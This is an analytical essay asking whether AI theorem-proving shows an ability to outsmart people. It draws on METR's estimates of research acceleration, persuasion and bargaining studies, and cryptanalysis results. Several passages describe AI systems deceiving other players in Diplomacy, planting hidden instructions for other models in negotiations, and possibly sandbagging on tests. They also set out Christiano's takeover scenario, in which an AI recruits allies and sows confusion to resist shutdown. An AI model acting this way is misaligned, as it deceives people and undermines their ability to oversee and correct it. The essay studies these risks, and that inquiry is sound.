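For someone relying on a model, its worst performance can matter more than its best. If each step of a job has a 97% chance of going right and nobody corrects the mistakes, a 20-step job has a 54% chance of being finished without a mistake, and a 100-step job has a 5% chance. Mistakes are easier to correct in mathematics than in most other tasks, because the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step and the model can try again.

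How much a model's weaknesses protect the people it is trying to outsmart depends on how many tries it gets. A fraudster who writes to a thousand people needs only one of them to pay, so only the fraudster's best attempts matter. A spy inside a ministry has to avoid mistakes every day, because one absurd slip could be enough to expose them. People could also look for a model's blind spots and exploit them, if they can make it do the tasks it does badly. A system that works through email and code might never face some of those tasks, such as counting mugs.

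### Speeding up AI research

AI research is the best place to look for carry-over that matters, because Dwarkesh Patel's indirect argument depends on carry-over there and because a better model is a real result rather than a test score. METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

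METR first had to establish whether progress had sped up. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts models on a single scale as Ho and colleagues do. METR compared how fast scores on this index had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. The comparison included models that Anthropic never released, dated from the day most employees could use them, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

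| Estimate | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval is too narrow for most purposes because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster.

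METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, so AI would account for about 80% of the extra year. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

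Doubling the pace of progress would require more than doubling the pace of the researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shows the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better methods and more training computation each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computation, better methods would have to contribute three units, triple their original contribution. If methods originally contributed twice as much as computation, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

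Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates a factor of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

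In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The match with Cotra's figure is less impressive than it looks, because changing a few of the assumptions behind her estimate could have produced 4 or 20 times, and the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the experiment has become hard to repeat. It randomly chooses which tasks a programmer may do with AI, and METR (2026) reported that by February programmers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. These tend to be the tasks on which AI helps most, so the experiment underestimates its benefit.

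Counting code can instead overstate productivity. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Kwa (2026) fed this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

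Sceptics have nevertheless had to moderate their position. Responding to an earlier claim, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that a fourfold gain would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as getting four hours of work from every employee for each hour that passed, including in meetings. Redwood thought that very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's central estimate is well above that range, but its lower figure, 1.3, is at the top of it.

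Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, staff collected about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. To "lead" a task, Claude has to do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

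Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Claude produced these figures about itself, so they warrant caution. The rise since February is more convincing than the level, because a grader that was consistently too generous by the same amount would still show the trend. Even so, a company could hand a quarter of its research tasks to an AI system and still have people make all the most important decisions.

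METR's interviews give a better idea of what has carried over. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Implementing an idea is mostly programming, where results can largely be checked, as in mathematics. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence about progress also comes from tasks with clear answers. So AI systems that are good at well-defined problems have also become useful for programming, but nobody has shown that practice at mathematics caused this.

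Some AI research tasks, such as deciding which experiments should get a month of computing time, are less like proving theorems. In this area, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. If Claude starts deciding which experiments to run and the resulting models are better, that will be stronger evidence of general ability than proving another famous theorem.

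## Whether solving problems shows an ability to beat opponents

Ruth was good at nearly everything, but she still paid about as much for her car as the dealer hoped to get. So even if an AI system's mathematical skill carried over to every other kind of problem, it might still lose to human opponents.

Proving a theorem involves no hidden information, because everything relevant follows from the statement and the axioms. The theorem stays the same while people work on it, and they don't have to deal with lies or retaliation. Failed attempts also have few consequences. OpenAI's model got no result on about nine in ten of the problems behind the October release, and lost only computing time. If a diplomat failed that often, people would soon stop dealing with them.

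| What it takes | Proving a theorem | Buying from the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what others know and want | Nobody else is involved | Ruth has to guess the lowest price he would accept |
| Acting under uncertainty | The problem is fully stated | She can't see inside the engine |
| Timing | A proof is as good next year as today | He may give way more easily at the end of a slow month |
| Resources | Computing time and a library | Cash, and another car she could buy instead |
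| Avoiding irreversible mistakes | One can delete a wrong step | She can't take back a remark about how much she loves the colour |

Contests still involve a lot of problem solving. Predicting the dealer's next offer is a problem, and a clever buyer should do better at it than a dull one. But being clever doesn't give Ruth more money to spend, and a proof doesn't show whether the system that found it can judge what a stranger is thinking. Researchers have tested some of these abilities directly, and their results are better evidence of those abilities than any theorem is.

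### Persuading people who are paid to resist

The paper *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* describes a 2025 experiment that came close to a real contest. According to Clark's *Import AI 414*, 1,242 people in the United States took a quiz of trivia and forecasting questions, such as whether the weather would get warmer over the coming days. Some took it alone. Others exchanged text messages with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI model.

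The persuader had to push quiz takers towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy and human persuaders could earn one for persuading, so their interests conflicted when the answer was wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was often more persuasive than the paid humans, whether the answer was right or wrong.

The model's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. People paired with it became less and less persuaded, possibly because they had begun to recognise its style. People learn from being fooled, whereas proving one theorem doesn't make a similar one harder to prove. The stakes were also small, and nobody could consult a friend.

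Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, was more persuasive than paid human persuaders, though it was poor even at competition mathematics. Models had this ability well before any could settle a famous problem, so the theorems of 2026 were not needed to establish it and are not a good measure of it.

In a much larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and measured how far the participants' opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. The study weakens the argument that developers can train models well only where there is an answer key, because asking people for their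 opinion before and after a conversation gives a usable score. But that score only measures a change in one opinion in one sitting, and nobody can run the same survey on a cabinet deciding whether to go to war.

### Bargaining and bluffing

Most of the evidence on bargaining comes from models negotiating with each other. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. Some entrants had their agents hide instructions for the other model in an ordinary message, which wouldn't work on a person.

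A model can be surprisingly easy for people to beat. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. That model is now very old, and later versions ran the shop better. Still, it was easily persuaded in the same year that an older model from the same company proved better than people at persuading. Getting one's way takes both persuasiveness and resistance to persuasion, and evidently the two don't always occur together.

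Unlike a mathematical problem, a decision in a game with hidden information may have no correct answer. Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and Mia can bet another $100. If she bets only when her hand is strong, her opponent will learn to fold. If he calls, he risks $100 to win $200. When one in three of her bets is a bluff, he wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two thirds of the time, so on average calling gains him no more than folding. Her best play is to bluff at random at that rate. Whether she should bluff on a particular hand has no correct answer, because if it did, her opponent could work it out too.

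Computer programs have long been able to beat people who hide things from them. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown (the OpenAI researcher mentioned earlier), beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players make private alliances and often betray them, and scored more than double the average of the humans it played with. Neither program could prove a theorem, so a machine can be good at beating opponents without being able to solve mathematical problems, the reverse of Anna's case.

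General-purpose models have shown some of the same skills. When the media company Every had several of them play Diplomacy against each other in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving the others. It drew Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed it. No people played, so we can't tell how o3 would have done against experienced human players.

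Go programs overtook people quickly, but an opponent can still find a way to beat them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But researchers later trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and it beat KataGo in over 97% of their games. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the program's main trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked version of KataGo.

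KataGo was still better than everybody at ordinary Go, but it lost because somebody had searched for the positions it handled worst. Proving theorems doesn't test a system against an opponent who does this. That matters for models that are brilliant on average but occasionally make absurd mistakes. An AI system could also study people's weaknesses just as patiently, and it would have far more written material to work from.

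### Games nobody has practised

An AI system can practice poker or Go as much as needed. Opponents in the real world often do something new, so it matters how quickly a system can learn to handle an unfamiliar situation. Patel considers this one of the main differences between people and current AI systems, since people are much faster at mastering video games they have never seen.

Video games make a convenient test because the player has to work out the rules and the goal while playing. In May 2025 Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel it was "kind of painful" to watch Claude struggle through a Pokémon game. Each new model got further, and the main problem seemed to be Claude's use of memory rather than its reasoning. By November 2026, according to Patel, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was predicting that AI systems would be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online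 shop for computer games, within the next year. A model had solved a Millennium Prize problem two months earlier.

A system that can't learn an unfamiliar game from a few hours of play will probably struggle with a human opponent who keeps changing tactics. Success at new games would be weaker evidence that it could outsmart people, because a player can restart most games after losing and see on the screen who has won.

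### Ciphers as contests

In cryptography, mathematics is a contest between people who design ciphers and people who try to break them. The designers want everyone without the key to fail, and many of them are among the best in the world at designing ciphers.

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to the AFP report *'Mixed feelings'*. An engineer, Carter Church, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that most of the ciphers on it had been solved since mid-September. Whoever enciphered the 1809 letter worked by hand, probably needed it to stay secret for a few months at most, and cannot respond by switching to a better code. Breaking it is therefore poor evidence of an ability to beat today's cipher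 designers, though it is better evidence of an ability to beat today's codebreakers, who had computers and had not managed it.

RSA, which secures much of the internet, was designed to withstand computers by relying on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 53 by 59 to get 3,127 is quick, but finding the two factors of 3,127 takes some searching, and with large enough primes the search becomes hopeless. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle chips to factor a number of 896 bits, or 270 digits. It was the second record in 16 days. Commonly used keys have 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and ordinary computers still can't break them.

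In November Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with old 1024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys, using less computing than before, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold saving in computing and says a single forgery takes four billion requests. At 1,000 requests a second, that would take about 46 days, and an operator who noticed could cut the attacker off. The agents improved on attacks that human experts had developed, but US standards had ruled out new signatures with keys this short more than a decade earlier.

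The results that Anthropic released on November 30 concern newer ciphers, designed to resist future quantum computers. Many of these use lattices. A lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the trees in an orchard, but in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the attacker is given a location and has to find the nearest lattice point. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds it seems to be extremely hard without the secret key, which works like a good map of the lattice. The most efficient schemes use *structured* lattices, whose extra symmetries make them quicker to work with. Designers knew that attackers might one day exploit these symmetries, and accepted the risk in return for speed.

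An internal Claude model found a way to exploit them with a quantum computer. The method matters mainly because of how the computation it needs grows with *n*, the size of each structured piece. It grows something like *n*^(log₂ *n*), which is much slower than 2^*n*. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2^*n* goes from 2^256 to 2^512, while *n*^(log₂ *n*) goes only from 2^64 to 2^81. Enlarging the pieces therefore adds much less security than experts had thought.

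These formulas show only how fast the number of operations grows, and that number starts extremely high. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which studied the results, has 21 experts from places such as MIT and Stanford, according to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the two US standards in question, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The known attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible.

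The design of the standards also gave some protection. To make a key stronger, the designers add more pieces and keep each piece at *n* = 256, which keeps the standards out of the range where the new method gains most. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who use these standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried key change than by waiting. CIRG expected the attack to improve and recommended continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support.

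The human designers have therefore held their ground in practice and lost some in theory. Anthropic's model found something about structured lattices that the experts had missed. It also found no better attack on the unstructured kind, and three of the four papers support the security of lattice systems, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. CIRG counts the failure on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. It asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how hard they had tried. (The panel itself used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost, so the defenders had machines as well.)

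Another discovery is probably the best evidence here of AI beating human designers, although outsiders know the least about it. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so generations of cryptographers paid to look for them had missed them. Three days before the statement, US agencies said that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks "cracked" is the wrong word. The companies are keeping their methods secret, so nobody else can yet judge how much the models did on their own.

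People also had time to respond. The companies told the government, and the government urged a faster switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. To use such a weakness against people, an AI system would have had to hide it from the researchers running the tests.

Cryptography is also an unusually mathematical contest. The designers publish their method and keep only the key secret. An attacker can try a billion ideas in private, and a correct factorisation or a readable message confirms success at once. The cipher can't change while somebody is working on it. So these results show that AI systems can find flaws that expert opponents overlooked in a plan they had already committed to, but show little about handling an opponent who is watching and can still change the plan.

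### Learning about people from inside a data centre

Current models may be weak against live opponents mainly because they have had so little practice. If so, it matters whether a future system could become good at beating opponents without that practice. Paul Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could. One reason he gave Patel in November is that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. It could start without expertise in politics if it could gain that expertise before its opponents noticed.

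Christiano had described such a contest the week before, in a lecture series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thought a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was to blame or the government was abusing its power.

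Allies would give an AI system the resources it lacks, because they have money and legal rights and can do physical work. It is also easy to imagine a system causing confusion. In late November, false rumours that an AI company had broken RSA spread so far that Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claims, Tangermann reports. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of remarks by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If people can cause this kind of confusion by accident, an AI system should be able to cause it on purpose.

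This argument did not come from the theorems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The mathematical results could make him expect such a system sooner, but they are not evidence that it would win.

The most serious objection seems to be the one in Tom Reed's *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026), which argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice and that AI companies lack the data to give their systems that practice. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the data doesn't exist. For example, plenty of people have written about how to win elections, but hardly any of that writing records the thousands of small decisions and reactions that make up a campaign. Reed compares training an AI on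 this writing to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

A company could try to simulate the practice, and Reed gives two reasons why this might fail. First, the system would have no way to tell whether it was improving. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test, so a simulated election would presumably be a much worse guide. Second, some of the necessary facts don't exist until people act. Nobody, including the voters, knows how voters will react to a candidate who has not yet run.

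Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plays rarely, and spends the weeks before a game working out his strategy with a document and a lot of online advice. Within about five minutes, his plan usually no longer matches what the other players are doing. He expects much the same to happen to the plans of a superintelligence that has just left the data centre.

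Reed also considers whether the system could learn as it went along, which is close to Christiano's later argument. He replies that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to develop a good learning method. This reply is the weakest part of his case, because a method for learning quickly might be testable on thousands of unfamiliar games and scientific puzzles, and people learn to handle bosses and landlords with brains that evolved before either existed. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher there, also doubts that an intelligence explosion would stop because AI excelled only in the lab.

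The sealed data centre is also somewhat unrealistic, because huge numbers of people already talk to AI models every day and developers can learn from those conversations which replies work. AI systems have therefore begun to accumulate the practice that Reed says is missing, at least in persuasion and small-scale bargaining. His objection is much stronger for rare, high-stakes events, such as seizing control of a company or outlasting a government that is trying to shut the system down. A system might get only one attempt at those, against opponents with years of practice at dealing with each other.

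One of the first developers of Lean, now a researcher at OpenAI, concedes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that the models' mastery of benchmarks may partly reflect people's inability to simulate the "novel and even adversarial situations" of the real world. The researcher no longer thinks such limitations reduce the risk much, because the models' ability to steer the world could keep growing anyway.

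### What has kept the risk low so far

In several real incidents during 2026, AI agents acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them. This is different from prevailing over those people, and METR has given its view on how close the models were to doing that.

On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals that people did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or the models' training. This judgement is more direct evidence about whether AI can outsmart people than any theorem, and it counts against the view that models of that generation could already do so. An OpenAI model had already disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May.

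METR was not very sure of its conclusion. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already change their behaviour in response. A model gains nothing by hiding a proof it has been asked for, but one planning to outsmart people might have good reason to do badly on a test of that ability.

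## How far the evidence should move an opinion

Direct tests of whether an AI system can outsmart people are few and hard to trust, so people will keep drawing conclusions from the theorems that AI systems prove. How far a theorem should move an opinion can be partly worked out by arithmetic.

### A worked example

To take illustrative numbers, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that an AI system could outsmart a capable human team. The system then solves a famous open problem. You think a system that could outsmart the team would have had a 90% chance of solving it. You still have to estimate the chance that the system would have solved it if it could *not* outsmart the team.

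Suppose there are 1,000 systems like this one, and 20% of them, or 200, could outsmart the team. Of those 200, 180 solve the problem. If 10% of the other 800 solve it anyway, that adds 80, for a total of 260. So 180 of the 260 systems that solve the problem, or 69%, could outsmart the team, and an opinion that started at 20% should move to 69%. The table shows the same calculation with two higher estimates.

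| Chance of solving the problem without being able to outsmart the team | Likelihood ratio | Systems that solve it | Share of these that could outsmart the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 | 180 + 80 = 260 | 69% |
| 45% | 90 ÷ 45 = 2 | 180 + 360 = 540 | 33% |
| 80% | 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 | 180 + 640 = 820 | 22% |

Three people could accept the same proof, start from the same 20%, and end up at 69%, 33% and 22%. Raising the 90% to 100%, so that every system that could outsmart the team is certain to solve the problem, makes much less difference. The results rise only to 71%, 36% and 24%.

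This is why people argue mostly about the first column. Answer keys, Deep Blue and earlier human work support a figure like 80%, while original ideas from a general-purpose model support one like 10%.

The starting probability matters too, so two people who agree on how strong the theorem is as evidence can still disagree about whether to worry. A ratio of 9 raises a probability of 1% to only 8%, but it raises 50% to 90%.

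Failure can also be more informative than success. If you chose the 80% estimate, a solution should raise your probability from 20% to 22%, but a failure should lower it to 11%, because only 20 of the 180 systems that fail could outsmart the team. People who are unimpressed by the successes because they expected them should therefore pay close attention to what the systems can't solve.

### Why ten results are not ten separate pieces of evidence

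Once a system has solved one famous problem, you know it is very good at mathematics, so you should expect it to solve others whether or not it can outsmart anyone. Treating each result as separate evidence therefore moves your opinion much too far. Suppose you settle on a ratio of 2 and then read about ten famous results. Doubling the odds for each one multiplies them by 1,024. Odds of 1 to 4 become 256 to 1, so your 20% turns into 99.6%.

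Suppose that, in the example, half of the 800 systems that couldn't outsmart the team are specialists, which solve 80% of famous problems, and the other half solve only 10%. Their average is 45%, so the first success still has a ratio of 2. The systems that solve the first problem are 180 that could outsmart the team, 320 specialists and only 40 of the rest. The specialists will probably solve the next problem too, so a second success is much weaker evidence that a system could outsmart the team.

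| Famous problems solved, without a failure | If you count each result separately | If you allow for the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 62% |

Even 62% is probably too high. It assumes that a specialist has the same 20% chance of failing at each problem, however many it has already solved. But the real results are more closely connected than that, because a few models at two companies produced most of them and some results made others easier. For example, Mowshowitz notes that Levent Alpöge's own timeline of the advances behind the Riemann proof begins with a result in OpenAI's October release.

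Some people had adjusted their expectations before the proof appeared. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner on November 19 where somebody asked whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. He replied that one couldn't be sure any more. AI had already shown that the important zeros of the zeta function lie within 3/8 of the line where Riemann expected them, an improvement on the previously known bound of 1/2. He learned of the full proof the next morning.

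Within about a week, the chance implied by a prediction market that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thinks the traders overreacted, though he also thinks 5% was too low. If the traders are right, a solution would be weaker evidence than the Riemann proof was. An event that you give a 50% chance can at most double your probability for any claim, because it rules out only half of what you thought might happen.

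A new result is informative now only if a brilliant specialist would probably not achieve it. A proof of another famous theorem would add little, because if a specialist with this record has a 95% chance of proving it and a system that can outsmart people has a 97% chance, the ratio is only 1.02. A new mathematical theory that other people find useful might be better evidence, though that would require an argument that building theories is related to handling opponents. The best evidence would come from contests. If a model kept beating experienced negotiators who had studied its weaknesses, its success would be hard to explain by skill at proving theorems.

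### Forecasts on the record

People can easily interpret a surprising result as confirming what they already thought. This is harder if they made a forecast, especially if they also wrote down in advance what the result would mean.

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out their forecasts. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and he included a rule for deciding which problem that was.

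He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves extremely fast, from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. But he called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it "doesn't bear that much on deep facts about intelligence".

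Yudkowsky won when models reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. But all the models failed on problem 6, typically the hardest, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). Christiano had said that a gold without the hardest problems would change his mind somewhat less. He had also considered whether observers should give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own, since Yudkowsky had rated the gold twice as likely. He concluded that this was too much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

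In March 2025, Daniel Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, three-to-one odds against AI producing papers on its own by 2030 that were as good as the best of 2025. Those odds imply a 25% chance that AI would succeed. The papers had to be in number theory and good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. A single lucky counterexample would not count, and each paper could cost no more than about $100,000 to produce, the estimated cost of having a human mathematician write one.

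While the bet was still open, Litt told Epoch AI that 25% now felt a little low. But he predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously in the next ten years. He gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being solved in that time, because mathematicians had some idea of what a proof should look like. They had long ago proved an analogous statement for curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements) and had been trying to adapt the argument to ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge describes the 2026 proof as descended from a different argument for that analogous statement. So experts had been looking in roughly the right place, which makes the proof slightly less mysterious but doesn't explain why they hadn't found it.

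By February 2026 Litt was writing, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in August, more than three years early, although the *Annals* had not yet accepted a paper by an AI. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he explained that he had misjudged the speed of progress and had also wrongly imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Models were doing good work in only a small part of mathematics, and they made up for the many human skills they still lacked with superhuman ones.

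This is useful evidence from somebody who had good reason to watch closely. Litt lost because models needed fewer human abilities than he had thought. If excellent mathematics doesn't require every ability mathematicians use to do it, it is even less likely to require the abilities people use to outsmart each other.

The post from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, scores forecasts that cover more than mathematics. In January its author made two predictions in each of five areas, one with a probability of about 80% and a harder one with about 20%. These are the results for two of the areas as of mid-August.

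| Prediction for 2026 | Probability in January | Result by mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | 80% | Yes, and several systems got full marks |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or theory journal could publish | 20% | Good enough as mathematics, but perhaps not as writing |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Very clearly not |

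In January, the author thought AI was about equally likely to write a publishable paper and to organise a wedding. AI then progressed much faster than predicted in mathematics, slightly faster in playing and designing games, and roughly as predicted in logistics and video. If general ability explained all of the unexpected progress in mathematics, we should have seen similar surprises elsewhere. These are only ten predictions by one person, and the author admits to choosing tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. But organising a wedding means keeping to a budget and coordinating with caterers and unresponsive relatives, so it has more in common with outsmarting people than the Olympiad does.

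According to Yudkowsky, people had also chosen the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. But a proof would be evidence of danger only if a harmless system were unlikely to find one, and Nick Bostrom's story about the hypothesis gives no reason to think so. In the story, a system that is already dangerous works on the hypothesis, and nothing implies that only a dangerous system could prove it. Williams considers the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

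### When it is fair to move the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often complain that sceptics raise the standard each time AI meets it. First a machine had to win at chess, then win a medal at the Olympiad, then prove something new. Litt told Epoch AI that there is "a huge temptation" to do this. When AI solves a problem, people learn both that the AI is capable and that the problem was easier than they thought, and it is tempting to notice only the second.

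In the example with the specialists, 400 of the 1,000 systems, or 40%, were specialists. Among the 540 systems that solved the first problem, 320, or 59%, were specialists. So one success should make you more confident both that the system could outsmart the team and that it is merely a mathematical specialist. Somebody who says "perhaps it's only good at mathematics" after a success may be reasoning well, as long as they also admit that they should now be more worried than before.

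A problem meant to test reasoning can instead test an AI model's memory. Epoch AI rates each problem in its FrontierMath benchmark for the background knowledge, amount of work and creativity it requires. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or more work, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings. GPT-5 and other models of that period showed the same pattern. Litt's explanation is that a person who lacks a certain fact has to work out that it might exist and then prove it, while a model that has memorised the literature can recall it.

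An objection to a test is more convincing if it is made before anyone passes, because it can't have been invented to explain away the result. In the discussion under Christiano's post, a former Olympiad contestant who had served on the jury of a similar contest argued that programs could grind through many Olympiad problems that people need insight to solve. The commenter thought a specialised program might score 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving problem 6. On the problems set ten years later, general-purpose models, rather than the specialised programs the commenter had in mind, scored exactly 35 points and failed at problem 6.

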